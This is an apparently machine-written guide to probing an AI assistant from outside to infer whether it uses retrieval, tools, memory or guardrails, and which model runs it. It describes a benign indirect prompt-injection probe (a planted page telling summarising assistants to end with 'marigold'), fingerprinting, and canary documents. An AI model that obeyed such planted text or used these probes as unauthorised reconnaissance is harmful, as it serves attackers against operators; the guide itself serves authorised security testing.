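# How to tell from outside whether an AI assistant uses retrieval, tools, memory and guardrails

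## What surrounds the model, and what an outsider can see of it

An AI assistant, such as the chat window on a shop's website, consists of a large language model (a program that writes text by predicting how a text will continue) and other software. The other software may look things up, keep notes about users or screen messages for forbidden content. The deployed stack is the model plus everything the operator has put around it, including the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions). Operators often don't disclose what is in the stack. Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Schrödinger's Closed Box* that many don't even disclose whether an assistant consults documents before it answers, and that outsiders find this hard to check.

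In a black-box test, a tester tries to work out what the stack contains using only what an outside user can send and observe. The idea comes from network security, where a tester sends packets to a remote machine and infers its operating system from small peculiarities in the replies. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) applies this method to identifying language models, with a tool named after the network scanner Nmap. To identify the parts around the model, a tester needs other probes. A probe is a planned input whose possible outcomes are evidence for or against the presence of a particular part.

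### One message through the stack

In an invented example, a customer asks a furniture shop's chatbot whether she can still return a lamp she bought in August. The chatbot is unusually well equipped, and a real assistant may have only two or three of the parts described below.

The customer's message first goes through an input filter. This is a type of guardrail, a filter outside the main model that checks inputs or outputs and can block, replace or reroute them. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* for NeMo Guardrails, a software library for building such filters, places this check before the call to the model and lets it allow, alter or reject the message. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a similar check on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosting models. If a message fails that check, the service discards the model's inference and replies with a preset text. An input filter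 can therefore remove words before the model reads the message, or block the message and send the customer a reply that the operator wrote in advance.

Next, the operator's software assembles the model's input. It puts the system prompt in front of every message, with instructions to be polite, discuss only furniture and never promise a refund. The system prompt can also include instructions to leave things out of the reply, but it doesn't filter anything itself. If the shop uses persistent memory, the software also adds saved notes from this customer's earlier conversations, such as her preference for short answers. Some designs load these notes once, when a conversation opens, and others look them up for each message.

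Then comes retrieval, or RAG (retrieval-augmented generation): the software fetches passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The part that selects the passages, the retriever, usually relies on an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors (lists of numbers), and picks the passages whose vectors lie closest to that of the question. Liu, Zhang and Long (2025), in *Mask-based Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write the two steps as

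$$\mathcal{P}_k = \text{RETRIEVE}(q, \mathcal{D}, k), \qquad r = \text{LLM}(s \oplus q \oplus \mathcal{P}_k)$$

Here $q$ is the user's question, $\mathcal{D}$ the document store, $k$ the number of passages, $\mathcal{P}_k$ the passages, $s$ the system prompt and $r$ the reply. The symbol $\oplus$ joins texts end to end. Jiang and colleagues give $k = 5$ as an example. For the lamp question, the passages would include the shop's returns policy. A further guardrail can drop or rewrite passages before they reach the model.

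The model now reads one long text that comes from the shop, the note-keeping software, whoever wrote the documents, and the customer. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many security weaknesses to the fact that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name.

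The model may answer at once, or it may produce a tool call, which is a request for other software to search, fetch, calculate, read or change something. In the example, the model needs the purchase date, so it requests a lookup in the order database. The shop's software runs the lookup, appends the result to the input and runs the model again. NIST calls a system that works in this loop an agent. The loop can repeat many times for one message. *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide to the API through which other programs use Anthropic's Claude models, gives a default limit of ten iterations per request for tools that Anthropic runs itself, such as web search.

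With tools, the parts also don't always run in the same order. A shop can search its documents before passing the question to the model, or it can provide the search as a tool that the model may or may not call. The customer may get the same answer either way.

The output filter comes last. On Bedrock, it replaces an offending reply with preset text or masks the sensitive items in it, and it passes an acceptable reply on unchanged, so a tester learns almost nothing about the filter from ordinary conversation. A filter can also send a request to a different model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes requests that trip a safety check on Claude Opus 5.5 and then run again on a less capable model, which writes the answer.

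Guardrails differ in which of these texts they check, so knowing only that an assistant has them doesn't establish what is checked. AWS lets an operator check only the user's own words and leave out the system instructions, search results and conversation history. Anthropic checks everything the model reads, including memory, files and search results, so a stored note can cause an innocent question to be blocked. Microsoft offers checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are still in preview and are available only for agents. If an operator configures only the input and output checks, nothing that passes between the agent and its tools is scanned.

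### What comes back to the tester

Pasquini and colleagues put the outsider's position in one line:

$$o \sim s(\text{LLM}_v(q))$$

The outsider sends a query $q$ and receives an output $o$. The unknowns are the model version $v$ and the prompting configuration $s$. Here $s$ is broader than in the previous formula and covers the sampling settings, the system prompt and frameworks such as retrieval. The sign $\sim$ marks a random draw, which is why testers repeat their probes and count the results. *LLMmap* tries to identify $v$ and treats $s$ as noise. Someone testing the stack wants to identify $s$ instead, and has to drop two of the paper's simplifying assumptions. The first is that a query never affects later queries, which is false if the assistant has persistent memory. The second is that the output is the only source of information, when there are often several others.

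**Reply text** is always available. It can contain facts too recent or too private for the model's training data, or wording that matches a particular document. An assistant's description of its own components is much weaker evidence. When Pasquini and colleagues asked models for their names, only a small subset, mostly open-source models, gave the right one, and two models from other developers answered that they came from OpenAI. A system prompt can also supply a false name. An assistant's answers are probably even less reliable about the parts around the model, since the model's input may not mention a filter that runs outside it.

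**Citations.** Links under a reply point to retrieval or web search, provided that the tester opens them. Models also invent references.

**Stop reasons and errors.** API responses often include a field that gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's values include one for a tool call and one for a refusal. The list in AWS's *MessageStopEvent* includes `guardrail_intervened`, which directly discloses a guardrail. Microsoft documents that Azure OpenAI instead returns an error for a prompt it classes as unsafe, with HTTP status code 400 (bad request). Anthropic returns its refusals with code 200 (success), so a tester who logs only errors will miss them. API responses may also count the tokens (word fragments) in the input, and a count far above the length of what the tester sent suggests that something else was added to the input.

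Extra steps add to the response time. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when one model declines before writing anything and a second takes over, the wait for the first byte includes the time spent on the declined attempt.

Testers can use the developer tools in any modern browser to see what a chat page sends and receives. The page sometimes receives more than it displays, such as document titles or status messages.

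**Logs of servers the tester owns.** A tester can put a page on her own server, give the assistant its address and check the log for a visit. She can also put a canary on the page, which is a harmless, random string that appears nowhere else. If the string turns up later, she can tell which path it took.

**Later sessions.** If a detail from one conversation turns up in a fresh one, the assistant has probably stored it.

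### API, chat product and website chatbot

The interface determines how many of these signals a tester gets. With a bare API, the tester's program calls the model provider directly. The tester writes the system prompt and supplies most of the tools, so the hidden parts are the provider's. A chat product is the provider's finished application, on the web or on a phone. A chatbot on a company's website usually runs on a provider's API, but the company's server sits between the tester and that API. The server receives the informative fields, and the company decides what to pass on. Companies vary a good deal, so the last column of the table is a rough guide.

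| Signal | Bare API | Chat product | Chatbot on a company's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply text | Yes, sometimes with the model's probabilities for each word fragment | Yes | Yes |
| Citations, search results | Separate fields in the response | Links, where the product shows them | If the company displays them |
| Stop reasons, errors | In full | As notices in plain language | Mostly hidden, or a stock apology |
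| Token counts | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Response times | Yes | Yes, with the product's own delays | Yes, with the company's delays added |
| Browser traffic | No web page involved | Yes | Yes |
| Logs of the tester's server | If a tool can fetch pages | If a tool can fetch pages | If a tool can fetch pages |
| Changes in later sessions | Rarely, as the caller normally resends the history | Yes, with an account | Depends on a login or cookie |

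When a safety filter stops a request to a Claude model, what an outsider can see depends on where the request was made. On the API, Anthropic returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and if the developer has set up a fallback, the response names the model that answered. In the chat product, the user sees a notice of the switch to another model and a label on the reply. A company that runs a website chatbot through the API gets the same fields as any developer, but its customers may see the second model's answer without a label.

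An unlabelled switch to another model can spoil a test. *AdaptPrint* (2026), a method for identifying the model behind a service, assumes that the model stays the same over a short series of queries, because upgrades happen over longer periods. But a filter can switch models within one conversation. After a switch, a conversation in Anthropic's chat products stays on the less capable model unless the user changes it back. On the API, conversations with fallbacks go straight to the substitute for about an hour. If a tester suspects a block, it is safer to start a new conversation, because some of the later results in the old one may describe another model.

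### Direct and indirect injection

Every part that adds text to the model's input can open an injection channel, a path through which text from someone other than the operator reaches the model and may act as an instruction.

In direct injection, the user writes the instruction. *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, published by the software security non-profit OWASP, applies the term to any user input that changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether or not the user meant it to. If the furniture shop's system prompt requires formal prose, but the chatbot rhymes after a tester asks it to answer in rhyme from now on, it has followed the user's instruction over the operator's.

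In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in other content, such as a website or a file. A tester might publish a page about lamps on her own server, with a line asking any assistant that summarises the page to finish with the word "marigold". She then asks the assistant only for a summary of the page. If the summary ends in "marigold", text from the page acted as an instruction. If the summary merely mentions that the page contains such a line, the assistant read the line but did not follow it.

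NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by what an attacker must control. Direct injection requires only access to the chat, while indirect injection requires control over a resource the model will read, and the user may be an ordinary customer who typed nothing unusual. Any assistant that accepts messages has the direct channel, but indirect channels exist only where the system brings in outside content through retrieval, tools or memory. The presence of a channel does not mean the model will obey instructions that arrive through it. A security tester still needs to know which channels are present before deciding what to examine.

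### Who wants to know, and on what terms

Buyers may want to check a supplier's claims, for example that an assistant answers from a curated medical database. Jiang and colleagues note that a service can have a database without retrieving from it. Auditors may want to know whether the database contains particular material. Liu and colleagues developed their test partly for this purpose, with copyright and the EU's data protection law in mind.

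Attackers want the same information. Published attacks on retrieval, such as planting false documents in the store, typically assume the attacker already knows that retrieval is in use, and Jiang and colleagues present finding this out as one use of their method. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the serving software from small numerical traces it leaves in the generated text. An attacker who knows which program serves the model can then use known flaws in that program. Pasquini and colleagues concede that malicious actors could use their tool but judge the benefit to defenders greater. That seems right for tests of the stack too, but since attackers can run the same tests, authorisation is the main difference between an assessment and reconnaissance.

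*LLMmap* asks anyone who uses the tool to get explicit permission from the application's owner, and its own attacks were run only in simulated environments that the researchers controlled. For a live assistant, the permission should be in writing and should name the accounts, the dates and the kinds of probe. The owner's permission may not be enough, because parts of the stack often belong to other companies whose terms of use still apply. For example, Anthropic lists penetration testing among the requests that may trigger its cybersecurity filter, which a chatbot's owner cannot waive. Anthropic has a verification programme for people with a legitimate defensive purpose.

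Testers should use invented personal details and accounts created for the test, since memory probes leave notes that would remain in a real customer's account. If a probe brings up a real customer's data, the tester should stop that line of testing, keep only the data needed for the report to the owner, and tell the owner promptly. Planted documents need an agreed location and removal date, because other users' questions may retrieve them until they are removed.

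Tools require the most care to test because a chatbot that can look up an order may also be able to cancel it, issue a refund or send an email. A tester who does not yet know which tools exist cannot be sure what a vague request will trigger, so testers should ask the assistant only to read or calculate things. They should test anything that would change a record in a test copy of the system, or wait until the owner has confirmed that someone can undo the change.

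## Planning the test: controls, number of queries and degree of belief

The simplest probe is to ask the assistant whether it searches documents, calls tools or remembers its users. The answer is weak evidence because the model may have no information about a filter that runs outside it, and retrieved passages can reach it as plain text with no label of origin. The model can also make up components, and the operator may have instructed it to deny having some of the real ones. *Invisible Traces* (Bhardwaj and Mishra, 2025) points out that an outsider cannot verify an application's description of its own architecture.

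Invented answers are also hard to spot. Sadi (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, gave language models questions that lacked a piece of information needed to answer them. The models asked for clarification on only 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. The wording of their answers didn't reveal that they were guessing.

Most of the measured error rates concern the narrower question of which model the assistant runs on. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models (26.8%) named the wrong developer as their own. In *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain hid questions about identity inside stories, pictures and unrelated tasks, and held ten conversations per prompt with each of 16 recent models. Depending on the model, between 0% and 82% of conversations included a flatly stated wrong identity. The rate also changed sharply between versions, from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6. Krishna and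 Jain expect models to do better when asked directly, and some do. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though never the exact model.

A developer can train a model to give its own name, but can't train it on parts that an operator adds later, so its answers about those parts are probably wrong more often than its answers about its name. The operator can describe the parts in the system prompt, but the tester doesn't know whether the operator did, or whether the description is true.

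A chatbot's description of itself can still suggest what to test. If it claims that it can look up orders, or lists its tools, the tester can probe for those specific abilities. Even a false answer can help if the chatbot gives it consistently. Pasquini and colleagues found that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly called itself Phi, so the error helps to tell the two apart.

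### Rival explanations and controls

Suppose the furniture shop's chatbot correctly says that customers have 14 days to return a sale lamp. The software may have retrieved the returns policy, or the operator may have copied the policy into the system prompt. The model may instead have seen the shop's website in training or guessed a common return period. The correct answer fits all four explanations, so it gives the tester little reason to prefer any of them.

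She should write the explanations down, note what each one predicts, and choose a probe on which the predictions differ. For example, the owner could change an obscure clause only in the document store, and give it a number that nobody would guess. If the chatbot then quotes the new clause, something must have read the store, because neither the system prompt nor the training data contains it. It would take another probe to tell whether the software retrieved the passage automatically or the model called a search tool.

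Pasquini and colleagues wrote down what makes a good query for telling models apart:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{v,v'}\big[d(\text{LLM}_v(q), \text{LLM}_{v'}(q))\big], \qquad \min_q \; \mathbb{E}_{s,s'}\big[d(s(\text{LLM}_v(q)), s'(\text{LLM}_v(q)))\big]$$

Here $d$ is a distance between two replies and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over pairs. The replies should differ as much as possible between models $v$ and $v'$, and as little as possible between two configurations $s$ and $s'$ of the same model. A tester of the stack instead needs replies that change when someone adds or removes one part but stay the same whichever model is underneath.

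Controls show how often a probe gives a positive result for the wrong reason. A control is the same probe run where the component is known to be absent, or where the tester never planted the information. To test for memory, a tester might mention in one session that she has a cat called Luna and ask for the cat's name in a later one. Luna is a popular name for cats, so a model without memory could guess it. If she asks the same question from a second account that never mentioned a cat, and the assistant answers "Luna" there too, the probe can't distinguish memory from a guess and she needs a less common name.

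Negative results also need a control. If the probe finds nothing, the component may be absent or the probe may not work. To distinguish these cases, the tester can run the probe on a test copy of the system in which the owner has switched the component on.

Each run should start in a fresh session, because earlier messages stay in the model's input and can change the next reply. The tester should also vary the wording. In Krishna and Jain's experiment, three of the 12 prompts produced the highest error rates, so a tester who used only one of those three would have overestimated the models' overall error rate. Five wordings in four sessions each are therefore more informative than one wording in 20 sessions. Alternating between target and control also helps, because an outage or an update then affects both.

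### Fixing the decision rule in advance

Before the first query, the tester should write down what counts as a positive result, how many runs she will make, and how many positives she will need to conclude that the component is there.

The definition of a positive can greatly change the result. Krishna and Jain sorted replies into four classes: a correct identity, a wrong one stated directly, a wrong one in hedged or role-play form, and an evasion. For the model MiniMax-M2.5, the error rate was 82% if only direct wrong answers counted and 96% if hedged or role-play ones did too. A tester who chooses between these counts after reading the replies can unintentionally choose the one that gives the result she expected.

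The stopping rule and the number of positives required strongly affect the risk of a false finding. Suppose runs are independent and a probe gives a positive result in 10% of them when the component is absent. A tester who makes up to ten runs and stops at the first positive will wrongly conclude that the component is present with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. If she always makes ten runs and requires at least four positives, the probability falls to 1.3%. A component that the probe detects in 80% of runs would still pass this rule more than 99% of the time.

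But some components are rarely detectable. If a chatbot calls its search tool in only 30% of the sessions that could use it, a rule that requires at least four positives in ten sessions will miss the tool about two times in three. For such a component, the tester needs a probe that almost never gives a false positive, such as a canary, so that one positive is enough. The tester can then run enough sessions to make the chance of seeing no positives acceptably small. With nine sessions, that chance is $0.7^9$, or 4%.

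### From results to a degree of belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change the tester's belief. In its odds form it reads

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\lnot H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\lnot H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \lnot H)}$$

$H$ is the hypothesis that the component is present, $\lnot H$ is the hypothesis that it is absent, and $E$ is the observed result. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the tester's odds for $H$ before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the component is present divided by its probability if the component is absent.

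Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 30% chance that a chatbot uses retrieval. Her probe detects retrieval in 80% of the assistants that have it and gives a false positive for 10% of those that don't, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.80/0.10, or 8. The prior odds are 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. Multiplying by 8 gives odds of 3.43 to 1, or a probability of about 77%. A second, independent positive result multiplies the odds by 8 again, to 27.4 to 1, or about 96%.

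A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.90, or 0.22. One negative would lower the tester's initial belief from 30% to 9%, and one positive followed by one negative would raise it from 30% to 43%.

The same arithmetic shows why an assistant's own answer is weak evidence. In an invented example, 60% of assistants with retrieval say they have it, and so do 30% of those without. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the belief that the assistant uses retrieval from 30% to 46%.

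The starting figure is a judgement, based perhaps on similar assistants or on the supplier's brochure. Someone who started at 5% would reach only 30% after the first positive result. A report should give the likelihood ratio alongside the final percentage, so that readers with a different starting figure can redo the calculation.

**Repeated probes.** The step from 77% to 96% depends on the word "independent". If the second probe is merely the first one reworded, and the first misfired because the operator had pasted the returns policy into the system prompt, the second will probably misfire too. The correct multiplier for the second result takes the first one into account:

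$$\frac{P(E_2 \mid E_1, H)}{P(E_2 \mid E_1, \lnot H)}$$

If a probe that has given one false positive on an assistant gives another 80% of the time, and a probe that has given one true positive gives another 90% of the time, the likelihood ratio for the second positive is 0.90/0.80, or 1.125. The second positive then raises the belief that the component is present from 77% to only 79%.

White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) report measurements in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* that show a similar effect. They trained a classifier to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, meaning the same model with the same system prompt, and tested it on system prompts that were not in its training data. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen matching pair scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one, where 0.5 is chance and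 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.768 for a single pair of conversations and 0.943 with 50 conversations per agent. If the 50 comparisons had been independent and the scores had followed bell curves, the AUC would have been almost exactly 1. Under those rough assumptions, about five independent comparisons would give 0.943. A likely reason is that some system prompts produce similar conversations however many the tester collects.

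These results also give likelihood ratios. At one setting, the classifier used a single pair and reported a match for 36.7% of true matches and 9.5% of false ones, a ratio of 3.9. With 50 conversations, the figures were 76.1% and 7.3%, a ratio of about 10.

A tester gains more from probes that fail for different reasons than from probes that all fail for the same reason. Pasquini and colleagues found that queries that were weak on their own could still add a lot to a varied set.

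**How many controls.** The 10% misfire rate in the example has to come from controls. Suppose the tester runs 30 and sees no false alarm. It would be a mistake to enter a rate of zero, because the likelihood ratio would then be infinite and a single positive would amount to proof. The highest rate $f$ that remains plausible at the usual 95% level satisfies

$$(1-f)^{30} = 0.05$$

which gives $f$ = 9.5%. In other words, a probe that misfires almost one time in ten still has a one-in-twenty chance of getting through 30 controls without a false alarm. As a shortcut, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of controls, so it takes about 300 clean controls to bring it down to 1%. Thirty repeats of one wording on one model don't count as 30 controls in this sense, since they may all succeed or fail together.

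The detection rate is uncertain too. If the probe worked in eight out of ten tests on a system known to have the component, the true rate could be between about 44% and 97%. If the detection rate is 44% and the misfire rate is 9.5%, the likelihood ratio is 4.7, and the first positive raises the belief from 30% to 67%, compared with 77% in the earlier example.

### Why the base model comes first

The best control for many probes is the same model with nothing attached. If the tester knows which model a chatbot runs on, she can usually send the same questions to that model directly through its API. If the chatbot gives the 14-day rule and the bare model doesn't, the rule probably didn't come from the training data.

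Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used official APIs in this way to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. On a medical question set, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through Google's own API and about 37% through the three resellers they examined. That gap doesn't identify what differs, so they also compared the replies' characteristic patterns, or fingerprints, and found that 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed to match the advertised model. They treat a match with some other model as support for a substitution, not as proof.

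A stack tester has to be just as careful, because a system prompt or sampling settings alone can make a chatbot behave differently from its bare model. She can reduce this problem by giving the control a few plausible system prompts of her own.

### How well testers can identify the model

LLMmap, a tool that Pasquini and colleagues published in 2024, sends eight fixed queries. It converts the queries and replies into vectors for a small neural network trained on replies from 42 model versions under many system prompts. LLMmap identified the correct version in 95.3% of tests. Three queries were enough for about 90% accuracy, which levelled off after eight. Accuracy was 81% for models added to its database only after training. The tests were fairly easy, since 80% of the simulated applications used neither retrieval nor a template that makes the model reason step by step.

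Later researchers got lower figures from LLMmap on their own test sets. Bhardwaj and Mishra measured about 74%. They added a second classifier that looks only at replies to ordinary prompts, and averaged its results with LLMmap's:

$$p_k = w\,c_k + (1-w)\,o_k$$

Here $c_k$ is LLMmap's probability for candidate model $k$, $o_k$ is the second classifier's, and the weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. The combination reached about 86%. Bhardwaj and Mishra also tried to get each application to name its model, using one language model to ask the questions and another to judge the replies. This worked 31.6% of the time.

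White and colleagues identified models from ordinary conversations instead of crafted queries. A "detective" model discussed customer support, negotiation and similar topics, and a simple classifier analyzed word choice, letter sequences, punctuation and sentence length in the replies. After a few turns, the classifier identified the base model with 98% accuracy, but it chose among only six models, which is much easier than choosing among 42.

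The same-agent test is also useful in a long assessment. If conversations from the first and last weeks no longer match, the operator may have changed the model or the system prompt, and the tester should repeat her controls. White and colleagues tried the test on the public assistants of five airlines, after removing airline names and swapping destinations. The AUC was 0.867 for single comparisons and 0.927 for 50. Different airlines are probably easier to tell apart than two versions of one assistant. When they trained classifiers to tell a system prompt from its paraphrase, accuracy fell below 80%.

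Fixed queries have a practical weakness, which is that a guardrail may stop them. *AdaptPrint* measured this with a filter that rejects off-topic questions. Across 18 system prompts, the filter rejected 133 of LLMmap's 144 query attempts. *AdaptPrint*'s own method generates questions that suit the assistant's subject, and the filter rejected three of 54. The method then compares the assistant's reply with those of the candidate models in three ways:

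1. Each candidate answers the same question.
2. Each candidate receives the first part of the assistant's reply and continues it, and the method compares the continuation with what the assistant actually wrote.
3. The assistant and the candidates all answer a follow-up question about the reply.

The second comparison works because a long piece of the assistant's own text constrains what comes next more than a short question does, so the hidden system prompt has less influence. With three starting questions, the method identified the right model among 27 candidates in 80.6% of cases. LLMmap's accuracy was 36.6% in the same trial, and 57.4% when there were only 12 candidates and the reference replies came from a wider range of system prompts. The researchers were comparing their own method with a rival, so the exact gap deserves some caution. The method can also return "none of these" when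 the top two candidates' scores are too close, but a strict threshold also rejects many correct matches.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that identification from outside remains less reliable than inspecting a model's weights because replies are partly random and the model's calculations discard much of the information about its weights before any text comes out.

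The most direct test on agents comes from Lasso, a security vendor. In *From Lab to Wild*, Siposova (2026) ran LLMmap on a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant, each built in turn on 13 different models. Each row of percentages below is therefore based on 39 trials.

| Condition | Exact model | Exact model or right family | Exact model among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
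| Bare model | 61.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Agent with its normal system prompt | 51.3% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Agent told to reply only in German | 38.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Agent with a hardened system prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% | 35.9% |

The drop from the bare model to the normal agent could be due to chance. The hardened prompt, which told the model not to identify itself, to follow a rigid format and to call a tool on every turn, had a much larger effect. Siposova's study came from a security-testing vendor, which has a commercial interest in showing that existing tools are inadequate. It tested mostly old models, almost half of them versions of Meta's Llama, and tried only one hardened prompt and one language other than English. But *AdaptPrint*, which didn't come from a vendor, found a similar weakness under realistic system prompts.

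LLMmap also reports how close the match is and how far the best candidate leads the next. These figures separated right answers from wrong ones reasonably well with the bare model and the normal agent, but not with the German and hardened agents, where a tester would have had no warning that the answer was unreliable. An AI agent that questioned the target and reasoned about its identity did even worse. It named the exact model in 7.7% of trials with the normal prompt, and 86% of its guesses across both prompts were Claude or GPT, whatever the target was.

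For an ordinary English-language chatbot, it is sensible to run the controls on the top three to five candidate models instead of trusting the first. If none of them can produce the chatbot's answer, it matters less which one is the true match. If the chatbot refuses to discuss itself or answers in a rigid format, the right model will often be missing even from the top five. The tester should then rely on controls that don't require knowing the model, such as a second account that never received the planted detail, or a question about a document that the owner hasn't yet added.

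## Testing whether the assistant retrieves documents

A tester who has a base model to compare against, or a shortlist of candidates, can look for retrieval. Most of the probes below work whether the software fetches passages for every message or the model calls search as a tool, which *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls agentic RAG. Detecting retrieval takes more sessions if the model chooses when to search.

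An answer that seems to come from the operator's document store can have four other origins:

- The base model saw the text in training.
- The operator fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on the operator's own documents.
- The operator pasted whole documents into the system prompt.
- The assistant found the text through a web search.

### Citations

Models invent references so often that a citation on its own is weak evidence of retrieval. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models through their APIs without web search. Depending on the model, between 10.2% and 98.4% of replies contained an invented reference. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of replies contained an invented reference and 31.8% gave one that was correct in every field. If an assistant with retrieval gave a fully correct reference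 90% of the time (a made-up figure), one such reference would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.318, or 2.8, in favor of retrieval.

An assistant that invents a reference may still be using retrieval. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that models with web search still invent citations. *GhostCite* (2026) measured invalid citation rates from 14.23% to 94.93% across 13 models, and online search had no consistent effect on those rates.

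Citations to the operator's own documents are better evidence, if the tester checks that the document exists and supports the claim. If the furniture shop's chatbot cites section 7.3 of an internal returns manual, and that section contains the rule, training data is an unlikely source, but text pasted into the prompt is still a likely one. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* suggests instructions that make the model give a section number, section title and exact quotation with each answer, and a model can follow them just as well with pasted text.

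### Facts newer than the model

A model can't have learned in training about events that happened after its release. The release date is a safer limit than the developer's stated training cutoff because, according to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. Knowledge can also end earlier than stated. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the reliable knowledge of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ended around September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. The model itself gave its cutoff as September 2021. It refused only 32.2% of questions about events after the measured cutoff, so the tester should ask for something hard to guess, such as an exact figure.

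The system prompt can also supply recent facts. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5. This part describes how Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026, and adds that Claude knows about these events "only from this notice". A later prompt from Anthropic contains the same notice and the names of the newest Claude models. An assistant with such a prompt could answer questions about the suspension or the newest models without retrieving anything.

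Even a date in the system prompt can create a false positive. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Most models that had learned about the reform still gave the old answer to a plain question, but gave the new one if the question named the reform. For four of the 16 models in one experiment, including Claude Opus 5.5, putting a date after the reform in the system prompt reduced the share of answers that gave only the old fact from 6–70% to 0–38%. If a chatbot's prompt includes today's date and the bare model used as a control has no date, the chatbot may give the new fact from training while the control gives the old one. The tester should therefore put the current date in the control's prompt and name the event in some of the questions.

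A correct answer about a recent public event also doesn't show that the assistant retrieves the operator's documents, because the answer could come from the web. If the shop's chatbot can give last night's football score, it probably has web search or a news feed, but it may never search the shop's documents.

### Facts found only in the operator's documents

The tester can rule out web search by asking about something in the operator's documents that no public page contains. The base model's training data is then also an unlikely source of a correct answer.

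An assistant's detailed answers may come from its system prompt rather than from retrieval. The prompt in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) contains several paragraphs about Anthropic's products, including model names and settings, and a notice that the model has no access to further documentation. Detailed answers about those products would therefore not be evidence of retrieval.

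To rule out fine-tuning, the owner can change a document during the test. For example, the owner could change the return period for sale lamps from 17 days to 23 and then back to 17, and the tester could ask about it after each change. A chatbot with retrieval should give the new figure once the software has updated its index, whereas a fine-tuned model will keep giving the old one until someone trains it again.

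The chatbot may still use retrieval even if it gets the answer wrong. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025) includes a type of error in which the model relies on its own knowledge instead of the passages it received. *RePCS* (2025) checks whether a system actually uses what it retrieves, and reached an AUC of 0.918 on one benchmark. A simpler precaution is to ask about something outside the model's own knowledge, such as an invented product.

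### A canary in a document

If the tester may add a document, a canary gives much stronger evidence. The shop's owner could write a care sheet for a lamp that doesn't exist, the Tarnholt, and give it a random part number of eight letters and digits. The test then has three steps:

1. Before the owner adds the sheet, the tester asks for the Tarnholt's part number in several fresh sessions.
2. The owner adds the sheet and waits for the software to index it. The tester asks again, without ever typing the number herself.
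3. The owner removes the sheet, and the tester asks again from an account that has never received the number.

If the number appears only in the second step, something read the sheet. There are about 2.8 trillion strings of this length, so a lucky guess is not a realistic explanation, and neither is the base model's training. Fine-tuning is very unlikely if the number appears within hours and disappears after the owner removes the sheet. The owner should keep the sheet off the public web, because otherwise a web search could find it. (A canary on a public page, combined with the server's logs, tests whether the assistant can fetch pages.)

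*The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026), which presents a method for identifying the retriever, notes that retrieval software usually splits documents into short passages. The part number should therefore be in the same sentence as the lamp's name. The sheet should contain no instructions, because whether planted text can control the assistant needs to be tested separately.

A canary may be missing because, for example, the software updates its index only at night or an output filter masks anything that looks like a code. A second canary made of ordinary words, such as an invented colour name, would pass such a filter without any attempt to evade it. A negative result has little value unless the owner can confirm that the sheet is in the index.

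### Retrieved passages or whole documents?

A canary shows that text from the document reached the model, but the software may have pasted in the whole collection instead of retrieving the document. Buyers often face this uncertainty because they can upload documents to a supplier's product without knowing what it does with them.

A model's input can now hold every policy and product sheet of a small shop. Anthropic lists a limit of one million tokens for Claude Opus 5.5, which is about 1,500 pages by OpenAI's estimate of roughly 200 pages for 128,000 tokens.

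Some products use both methods. Anthropic's *Retrieval augmented generation (RAG) for projects* (2026) explains that Claude loads a project's documents in full until they approach the input limit, then switches to a search tool. It can switch back if the user removes documents. OpenAI describes a different mixture in ChatGPT Enterprise, but warns that the details may change. For a single long document, the software pastes in the first 110,000 tokens, and the model can reach the rest only through search. The model would therefore see a canary on page 3 directly but need search to find one on page 300. The tester should use a collection about as large as the real one and put canaries both early and late in long documents.

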